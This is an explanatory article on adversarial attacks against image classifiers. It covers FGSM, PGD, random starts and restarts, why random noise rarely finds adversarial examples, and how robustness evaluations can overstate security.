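# Randomised and deterministic adversarial attacks as tests of classifier vulnerability

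## What an adversarial attack does and where randomness can enter

A classifier is a program, usually a trained neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a photograph of a peacock that a network labels correctly, next to an altered copy that looks the same to people but that the network labels a scorpion.

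Researchers run such attacks partly for security, since people who send spam or malware benefit from finding inputs that a filter gets wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a second reason in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which is that if a determined search finds no failures, accidental disturbances will probably do no harm either. Some attacks are deterministic and return the same result whenever they are run on the same input and model. Others are randomised, so repeated runs explore different changes.

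### Scores, margins and allowed changes

A classifier is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is the score of $y$ minus the best score among the other classes:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

The answer is wrong once the margin falls below zero.

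An attack needs a limit, because a large enough change turns an image of a peacock into an image of something else. The perturbation set $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that the attack may make. Usually these are all the changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ that keep the input valid (with pixel values between 0 and 1, say). Size can be measured with different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value, so a limit on it lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts the input values that changed.

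The choice of norm and $\varepsilon$ affects how robust a model appears. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a model that resists small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. When they varied $\varepsilon$ for published defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 of the defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the $\ell_2$ norm. A claim of robustness without a norm and an $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but the limits are precise enough to test.

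### The search as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The classifier's scores are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An attack can also use the negative of the margin, which has the advantage of turning positive exactly when the answer becomes wrong.

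The simplest way to attempt the maximisation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each input, keeps only the signs, and moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

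$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

This takes one gradient computation and no random draws. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

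$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which returns the attack to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the allowed region around the original input. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. This version uses the sign of the gradient because it works with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For $\ell_2$, the attack instead divides the gradient by its length.

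A small case makes the arithmetic visible. Take three inputs, two classes, and a linear classifier whose margin for class A is

$$m(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5$$

The input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ belongs to class A. Its margin is $1.0 - 0.4 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so the classifier is correct. Suppose each coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.15$. With two classes the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which rises as the margin $m$ falls, so its gradient with respect to the input has the opposite signs to the weights (minus, plus, minus). FGSM therefore moves the input to $(0.35, 0.55, 0.45)$. The margin falls to $0.7 - 0.55 + 0.225 - 0.5 = -0.125$, the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.76, and the classifier predicts B.

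PGD with $\alpha = 0.1$ reaches the same point in two steps. The first reduces the margin to 0.05. The second would move each input 0.2 from where it started, but the projection reduces that distance to 0.15.

The margin fell by 0.525, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights and the largest drop any allowed change can produce. The best change depends on the norm. Bastounis and colleagues derive a formula for linear classifiers that gives the smallest change needed to bring this margin to zero. Under $\ell_\infty$, every input changes by about 0.114. Under the Euclidean norm, the change is proportional to the weights and has a length of about 0.175. Under $\ell_1$, only the first input changes, by 0.2, because it has the largest weight.

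Real inputs have thousands of dimensions, and the sum of absolute weights grows with their number, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks are not linear, however, so the example does not explain how they fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary inputs and their FGSM versions lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is why PGD recomputes the gradient and why its starting point can matter. Given enough steps, PGD reaches the same corner from any start on the linear classifier above, but on a curved loss surface two starts can lead to different local maxima of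 the loss.

The loss can also make the search fail. Multiplying every score in the example by 1,000 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but raises the margin at $x$ to 400. The probability of the wrong class is then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero and FGSM does not move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence, where dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work far better. They propose a loss that divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss.

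### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need gradients, so they require white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which are sometimes the scores for every class and sometimes just the predicted class. The number of queries is often capped. A black-box attacker can use those outputs to search for an adversarial example directly, or can attack a substitute model and hope that the same changes work on the target. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Its accuracy was 89.3% under their strongest white-box attack and 95.7% when they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the results.

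A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, since a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge of the model. But a particular white-box attack can do worse than a black-box one. In Croce and Hein's tests of one CIFAR-10 model, a gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack, a black-box random search, reduced it to 20.44%. Gradient masking, where the gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist, produces gaps like this.

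### Where the random draws go

In PGD, randomness usually enters at the start. The attack begins either at the original input or at that input plus a random change from the perturbation set, and each later step follows deterministically from the one before. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, norm and optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks. In their scheme, the random start can be turned on or off independently of the other components, and it is the only difference between PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method.

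An attack can also choose the proposed change itself at random. In random search, the attack draws a candidate change, checks its effect on the loss, and keeps it only if it helps. This method needs no gradient, so it suits black-box access. An attack could also combine the two approaches by following the gradient and adding noise to each step. PGD makes its random change only once, but Sheatsley and colleagues note that it could come at every iteration.

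The remaining places where randomness can enter are choices that an attack can make either by a fixed rule or at random. A targeted attack pushes the input towards one particular wrong class. Croce and Hein use a deterministic rule, targeting the nine wrong classes with the highest scores at the original input, but an attack could also draw its targets at random. An attack under the $\ell_0$ norm must choose which input components to alter, and it can rank them by their influence on the scores or draw them at random. An attack may therefore be random in one part and deterministic in the rest, so it helps to identify the random part before attributing a result to randomness.

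Computers produce these draws with a generator whose whole sequence follows from a starting number, the seed. Fixing the seed makes a randomised attack repeatable: on the same software and hardware, the same input and model give the same result. This helps others check the work, but it doesn't make the attack stronger or its starting point less arbitrary. Running the attack with ten different seeds gives ten different searches, and the spread of their results indicates how much a single run depended on luck. Changing the seed used in training changes the model under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network design with five seeds and got an error rate of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once.

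### Noise tests, randomised attacks and randomised classifiers

The word "random" covers three quite different experiments here, and results about one often get read as results about another.

A random noise test draws random changes to the input and counts the errors, without searching for a change that causes one. In the three-input example, a uniform draw from the allowed cube causes an error only about 1.2% of the time, although FGSM succeeds at once. Someone who saw only the noise result might call the classifier fairly safe at this input. Noise tests measure the effect of typical disturbances but can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

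A randomised attack uses random draws to search for the worst case, so poor results from random noise alone are not evidence against it.

In a randomised classifier, the model itself is random. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, study one that picks a network from a collection, with fixed probabilities, each time it gets an input. The same adversarial example may therefore succeed on one query and fail on the next. They count a change to the input as adversarial if it lowers the average accuracy. Fixing the attacker's seed does not remove this variation, and varying results from a randomised attack do not show whether the model's own answers vary.

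### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Anyone can check an adversarial example, however the attack found it, by measuring the change to the input and running the classifier on the result. A failed attack tests only a limited number of points in a set that contains vastly more, and the classifier may misclassify any of the others. No finite number of failed runs is enough by itself to prove that the set contains no adversarial examples.

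Attack success rate and robust accuracy summarise an evaluation. Attack success rate is the share of tested inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example, though studies use different denominators. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an attack fools it on 450 of those 900, the success rate is 50% when only correctly classified images are counted and 45% when all images are. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the attacks find no adversarial example. Here that is the other 450 correctly classified images out of 1,000, or 45%.

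Measured robust accuracy counts an input as correctly classified when the attack finds no misclassified version of it, even if one exists. It is therefore an upper limit on the true value for the tested inputs, and a stronger attack can only lower the measured value. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts (fresh runs from new starting points).

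The gap can be far larger. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. For one CIFAR-10 defence, a version of PGD gave a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with their rescaled loss, aimed at specific wrong classes. The defence's own paper had reported 31.4%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

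AutoAttack did not find the lowest possible robust accuracy either. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an algorithm to choose which attacks to combine, and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. Scionis and colleagues compare an attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This shows how much weaker it is than the other attacks, but the pool's result is still only an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

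Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check whether an attack is too weak to trust by altering the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. They keep all of the network except its last layer, sample points well inside the allowed region and on its edge, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every sampled edge point is then an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries, to see whether the planted examples are easy to hit by chance. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. An evaluation that fails gives no good reason to believe in the defence, though the defence may still be sound. In these 11 cases, stronger attacks did break the defences.

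A lower bound on robust accuracy has to come from mathematical proof, which is available for some models. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST classifier with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two.

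## Why random noise alone seldom finds adversarial examples

In the three-input example, random changes from the allowed cube caused an error in about 1.2% of draws. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, the rate can be so low that no practical number of draws would find an error, even when an adversarial example is very close by. This is mostly due to geometry, and it occurs even when the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the correct class ties with another for the highest score) is flat.

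### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at Euclidean distance $e$ from the input. The best attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by just over $e$. A random change of length $r$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and only its component towards the boundary helps.

A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw $n$ independent numbers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from a standard normal distribution and divide them all by the length of the list, which is close to $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. All directions are equally likely, so we lose nothing by letting the first axis point straight at the boundary. The change then moves the input a distance of $r g_1/\sqrt{n}$ towards the boundary and crosses it if that distance exceeds $e$. The probability of an error is therefore about

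$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,e}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. The square root of that is about 55, so a random change typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 1/55 of the change's length. If the noise is ten times as long as the best attack ($r = 10e$), the probability of an error is $\Phi(-5.54)$, or about 1.5 in 100 million per draw. Over 2,000 draws, the chance of at least one error is about 3 in 100,000. If the image had only 100 values, noise of the same relative length would cause an error in 16% of draws.

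Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a strict version of this. Their Theorem 1 concerns changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r \geq e$ around the input, again with a flat boundary:

$$P(\text{error}) \leq \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{e^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

Drawing from the whole ball instead of only its surface makes almost no difference, because in 3,072 dimensions about 95% of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. At $r = 10e$ the bracket equals 0.99, so each extra input multiplies the bound by about 0.995, which halves it every 138 inputs. For CIFAR-10 the bound is about 1 in 10 million, which is above the estimate of 1.5 in 100 million because the bound is a guaranteed upper limit. For an image with 150,528 values, a common size for larger photographs, the bound is below $10^{-328}$.

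This exponential fall depends on keeping $r/e$ fixed as the dimension grows. Independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The $\sqrt{n}$ then cancels, and the probability of an error is $\Phi(-e/\sigma)$ in any dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this relation in reverse, to infer the distance from the error rate. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, its boundary is about 0.23 away, while the noise has a length of 5.54. Random noise can therefore cause errors if it is long enough, but in this example it is more than twenty times as long as the shortest change that causes one.

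### Searching inside a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had earlier asked how far an input must move along a random line before the classifier's answer changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is of the order of $\sqrt{n}\,e$, where $n$ is the input dimension and $e$ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55. They found this encouraging for classifiers that face only random noise, since even an input very close to the boundary can tolerate a lot of it.

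Their more surprising result concerns a mixture of noise and attack, which they call semi-random noise. They pick a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, meaning all the changes one can build by combining $m$ random directions, and then search inside it for the shortest change that causes an error. For a linear classifier, the best direction within the subspace is the projection of the weight vector onto it. A random subspace captures on average a fraction $m/n$ of that vector's squared length, so the shortest successful change has a length of about

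$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;e$$

When $m = n$, this is the ordinary attack, and when $m = 1$, it is the random line. If $m$ is only 1% of $n$, the shortest change that causes an error is ten times as long as the best attack. For CIFAR-10, a search over about 31 random directions should therefore find an error at a length of roughly $10e$, whereas a single random draw of that length succeeds only 1.5 times in 100 million.

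Real boundaries curve, and Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries, provided they don't curve too sharply. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that fits on either side and touches the boundary there. If the smallest of these balls has a radius of at least $5n/m$ times $e$ (somewhat more when $m$ is small), the shortest change in the subspace stays within a constant factor of the flat prediction with high probability. This condition is demanding, since the radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary for $m = n/100$, and more than 15,000 times for a single random direction on CIFAR-10.

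They could not measure this curvature directly in high dimensions, so they tested the prediction instead, on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they averaged over 1,000 images, using a new random subspace for each image. The measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the full dimension. They also built a subspace out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. A combination of these words too faint to notice in the picture made a network classify it as a pineapple.

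### Noise tests on trained classifiers

Sutton and colleagues tested how often random noise fools networks that an adversarial attack fools easily. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and part of a German traffic-sign dataset into two-class problems, and trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used the pretrained networks ResNet50 and VGG19 with 20,480 validation images.

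Their attack is a Euclidean version of FGSM, so it moves in a straight line along the gradient at the original image. It tried 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5 and recorded the shortest that changed the classifier's answer. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball and rescaled them for each image to 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the recorded attack length. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed the answer.

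The table gives their test results. The first three rows are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes in each dataset. The attack column gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify, and the noise columns give shares of those misclassified images.

| Data and network | Input values | Accuracy | Fooled by attack | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
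|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 3,072 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 784 | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 2,700 | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.52% | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

On ImageNet, noise of one, two or five times the attack length produced almost no errors, so those figures were not reported. The contrast was clearest for ResNet50. The attack made it misclassify 94.2% of the images, but 2,000 draws of noise ten times as long as the attack made it misclassify only 2.5% of those.

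The noise in these tests was large. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94 and changed no pixel value by more than 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching noise had a length of 19.41, and one draw changed a pixel value by as much as 1.83. The network misclassified the cat in only 83 of the 2,000 draws. For a picture of an aeroplane, only 4 draws caused a misclassification.

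Because random noise rarely pushes an image across the decision boundary, training on noisy images also corrects few errors. When Sutton and colleagues added strong noise during training (up to 1 in either direction on every pixel value), accuracy on automobiles against birds fell from 96.65% to 88.40%, and the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose from about 86% to 99%. For aeroplanes against automobiles, that share fell from 87% to 74%, but accuracy also dropped by 12 points.

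### Why noise fooled more images than a flat boundary allows

The experiments support the claim that noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but they don't fit the flat-boundary calculation. The calculation predicts that noise at ten times the attack length would fool about 0.003% of the CIFAR-10 images, but it fooled 41%. At five times the attack length, the predicted chance is about $10^{-25}$ per image, but the noise fooled 2.6% of them.

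The 41% figure depends partly on which pairs went into the median. Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the figure ranges from 4.7% for deer against horses to 58.8% for dogs against trucks. The median is about 29%, which is still roughly ten thousand times the prediction.

One likely reason is that the attack overestimates the distance. Sutton and colleagues describe the recorded length as only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. A straight line along the first gradient may not be the shortest route, and for about 10% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images it reached no error at any length up to 5. The overestimate would not have to be large. If the true distance were the recorded length divided by 1.6, noise ten times as long as the recorded attack would be sixteen times as long as the best attack, and a flat boundary would give about a 41% chance of at least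 one error in 2,000 draws. The cat picture would need a larger correction, because its 83 errors in 2,000 draws fit a flat boundary at a distance of about 0.6, a third of the recorded 1.94.

The results at other lengths are harder to explain this way. The attack would have to be more than three times as long as necessary to account for the 2.6% at five times the attack length, and more than eleven times as long as necessary to account for the 2.5% on ResNet50. Some of these images may lie very close to the boundary. The tested lengths were about 0.02 apart, so an image only 0.002 from the boundary would be recorded as 0.02 away, ten times its true distance.

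The other possible explanation is curvature. If the boundary bends towards the input, noise that moves the input mostly sideways also brings it closer to the boundary. At a sideways distance $r$, a boundary with an average radius of curvature $R$ is nearer by about $r^2/2R$. With $r = 10e$, a radius of about $130e$ is enough to produce the 41%. A bend this slight would be hard to see in a picture of the boundary near the image, but it would violate the condition in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues.

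Their measurements are harder to reconcile with boundaries that bend this much. With that much bending, a search in a random subspace of dimension $m = n/100$ would have found errors at about $7.7e$, but the average on a CIFAR-10 network was about $11e$. However, that was a different network, and an average can hide a minority of images with strongly curved boundaries.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from curvature measured at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, it tended to bend away on average, which would make noise less effective than the calculation for a flat boundary predicts. The bending was also weaker in random subspaces than in those an attack picks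 out. However, these measurements were taken close to the image, and the boundary could bend differently at the much greater distances reached by noise ten times as long as the attack.

Paiton and colleagues also give good reason to think the boundary is not a single plane. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. If the boundary were a single plane, no direction perpendicular to the shortest route would reach it, but they kept finding boundary points, at distances that grew slowly. Sutton and colleagues' estimate that the boundary comes close in only "one or a few specific adversarial directions" therefore seems too low. But extra pieces of boundary add little to the success of noise. For noise to reach 41% success from flat pieces alone, an image would need about 18,000 of them, all as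 close as the nearest.

The differences between class pairs are consistent with both main explanations. If the boundary were flat and the distance estimates correct, the share of images fooled should depend only on the ratio of noise length to attack length. But in the CIFAR-10 results, it also varies with the absolute length. In the fifteen pairs with an average attack length of 1.2 or more, noise at ten times that length fooled at least 23% of the images. In nine of the ten pairs with an average below 0.7, it fooled fewer than 19%. Longer noise may reach regions where the boundary bends inwards, or the longer attack lengths may overestimate the distance to the boundary more.

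The Fashion-MNIST result is also inconclusive. With the listed 784 inputs and a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the attack should fool 99% of the images, far more than the observed 57%. But Sutton and colleagues also copied the grey channel into three colour channels, and if the noise differed between the copies, the predicted share drops to about 0.1%.

For CIFAR-10, the overestimated distance seems to explain more than curvature does. This explanation requires only a modest error in an attack that takes a single gradient. It also agrees with *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which found that most test points lay close to the relation between noise errors and distance expected for a flat boundary. A multi-step attack on the same networks could test this. If it found an adversarial version of the cat with a perturbation of length about 0.6,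 curvature would explain little in that picture.

### Stability under noise and stability under attack

"Stable" can therefore mean two things, and Sutton and colleagues define both. A classifier $f$, taken here as the function that returns the predicted class, is $\varepsilon$-stable at $x$ if

$$f(x+s) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ of length at most } \varepsilon$$

It is $\varepsilon$-stable with confidence $v$ if a change drawn from a stated distribution on the same ball leaves the answer alone with probability at least $v$:

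$$P\big(f(x+s) = f(x)\big) \geq v$$

The first definition rules out any successful attack within the ball. The second allows adversarial examples as long as they are rare under the chosen distribution. In the flat CIFAR-10 case the classifier is $10e$-stable with a confidence of about 0.99999998, and it fails to be $10e$-stable in the first sense because a change barely longer than $e$ defeats it. Both statements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the disturbances come from chance or from an opponent. (Estimating such small error probabilities takes special sampling methods, and estimating how far an output can move from noise alone meets the same difficulty.)

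The theorem for a single input carries over to whole datasets. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes spread over two overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary midway between the centres. If each centre lies a small fixed distance from the boundary, the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate as the dimension grows. Nearly every input then has an adversarial example only slightly further away than that distance, yet the chance that noise of fixed length causes an error shrinks to zero. They also prove a more general bound for boundaries shaped like gently warped planes.

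They also construct a case in which noise finds the errors. Each class fills half a ball, with the two flat faces facing each other and the boundary midway between them. In high dimensions, almost all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face, at a typical distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there is a gap between the faces, every input is at least half the gap's width from the boundary, and errors from noise again become exponentially rare.

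Without a gap between the classes, typical inputs move closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, at the same rate as the part of the noise pointing towards the boundary shrinks. The error rate therefore stays above zero in any number of dimensions, and for noise as long as the radius of the ball it settles at about one in four. This agrees with the square-root result of Fawzi and colleagues, since the noise is now about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the typical distance to the boundary. Such a classifier would be undesirable, because tiny accidental changes would often alter its answers. A gap protects against those changes, so a noise test misses the adversarial examples that remain.

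## Random starting points and repeated attempts

A random change to an image rarely causes an error by itself, but it can be a useful starting point for an attack. The starting point determines the path PGD follows, so a different one can lead it to adversarial examples it would otherwise miss.

### Two ways a fixed start can fail

A classifier with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let $\varepsilon = 1$, so that the attack can choose any change $\delta$ from $-1$ to 1, and suppose the margin is

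$$m(\delta) = \begin{cases} 0.4 - 0.375\,(-\delta - 0.2) & \text{if } \delta < -0.2 \\ 0.4 & \text{if } -0.2 \le \delta \le 0.2 \\ 0.4 - 0.75\,(\delta - 0.2) & \text{if } \delta > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

The margin is flat around the original input. It falls slowly to 0.1 at the left end and faster to $-0.2$ at the right end, so every change above about 0.73 causes an error.

An attack that starts at the original input and uses the negative margin as its loss finds none of these errors. The gradient there is zero, so FGSM and PGD don't move, and rerunning them gives the same result. If PGD instead starts at 0.3 and takes steps of 0.1, after five steps it reaches 0.8, where the margin is $-0.05$ and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

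Starting at $-0.3$, PGD moves left until it reaches the limit at $-1$, where the margin is still 0.1. It gets stuck at this poor local maximum because any step back lowers the loss. If the attack draws its starting point uniformly, it has a 40% chance of landing on the right-hand slope, 40% on the left-hand slope and 20% on the flat stretch. One run therefore succeeds with probability 0.4, and at least one of five runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%.

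A nonzero gradient at the original input can also point an attack in the wrong direction. If the flat stretch sloped slightly, so that the margin fell towards the left, FGSM and PGD would go from the original input to $-1$ every time.

These are small cases of gradient masking. A random start helps most when the misleading region is small. If the margin were flat from $-1$ to 0.9 and dropped below zero only after that, 95% of random starts would land on the flat part and stay there. When very large scores make the computed gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, the attack needs a different loss, because a random start in thousands of dimensions barely changes the scores.

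### A random step before the fast gradient method

Training can produce gradient masking by accident. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack builds from the training images. If the attack is FGSM, the training loss can fall because the network becomes more robust, or because the loss surface becomes so curved around each image that the gradient there gives the attack a poor direction.

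*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2017) reports signs of this bending in ImageNet networks. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to white-box single-step attacks, but single-step attacks transferred from other models caused more errors than the white-box ones. The white-box attacks must therefore have been following misleading gradients.

They suggested taking a small random step first, to get away from the bent region, and computing the gradient afterwards:

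$$x' = x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad x'' = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'), y))$$

$g$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so each input value moves up or down by $\alpha$ with equal probability. Together, the two steps change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The attack still needs only one gradient computation and amounts to a one-step version of PGD with a random start.

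In the one-input example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the random step lands at $-0.5$ or $0.5$, and the gradient step continues to $-1$ or $1$. The attack succeeds half the time, whereas plain FGSM never does.

However, the random step uses up part of the allowed change. On the linear classifier with three inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, FGSM always succeeds because the gradient is the same everywhere. With $\alpha = 0.075$, the gradient step lowers the initial margin of 0.4 by only 0.2625. The random step has to lower it by more than the remaining 0.1375, which happens for two of the eight sign combinations, so the randomised attack succeeds only 25% of the time.

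Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step made the attack stronger on every model they tested, including those without adversarial training, even though it left less of the perturbation limit for the gradient step. The gradients at the original images must have been poor enough for the random step to help anyway. Networks trained on the randomised attack still gained little robustness to attacks that take many steps.

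### The arithmetic of restarts

Each run of PGD with random restarts usually starts by adding a random change to every input, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and then takes a fixed number of gradient steps. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) check the classifier's answer after every step of every run, and count an image as robust only if the answer is correct every time. An attack with 40 steps and 20 runs needs up to 800 gradient computations per image.

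If one run succeeds on a given input with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of $R$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 5% for one run, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. But $p$ differs between inputs, which changes how the total success rate grows with the number of runs. The table compares three hypothetical sets of inputs, all with an average $p$ of about 0.025.

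| Runs | Every input has $p = 0.025$ | Half have $p = 0.05$, half have $p = 0$ | Half have $p = 0.05$, half have $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 32.1% | 32.2% |
| 100 | 92.0% | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 81.6% |

A single run gives the same result in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that is vulnerable on every input from one that is vulnerable on half of them. In the middle case, the success rate levels off near 50% over repeated runs because the attack has broken almost every input it can break.

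Every input in the last column's set has an adversarial example that the attack can reach, yet the column looks much the same up to 200 runs. The rate rises by less than one point between 100 and 200 runs, so someone might well stop there. A plateau shows that more runs of this attack, at about the same scale, are unlikely to find much more, but it does not show that the remaining inputs are robust.

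By the same arithmetic, repeated failures on a single input only put an upper bound on $p$. If 100 independent runs all fail, $p$ is below about 0.03 with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the bound is about 0.003. Even $p = 0$ would only mean that this attack, with its particular loss, step size and distribution of starts, never succeeds. For example, PGD from the original input has $p = 0$ on the one-input classifier, even though an adversarial example exists.

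Most of the computation for restarts also goes to inputs that the attack never breaks. In the middle case with up to 100 runs, an attack that stops at the first success needs about 20 runs on average for each breakable input and all 100 for each of the others, so about 83% of the runs go to the others.

### Restarts in published evaluations

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study the loss surface as well as to strengthen their attack. They ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starts around the same image and recorded the final losses. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This supported their idea of security against a "first-order adversary", any attacker who relies on gradients. If the local maxima that PGD finds are about equally bad for the classifier, another gradient-based attack probably won't find a much worse one.

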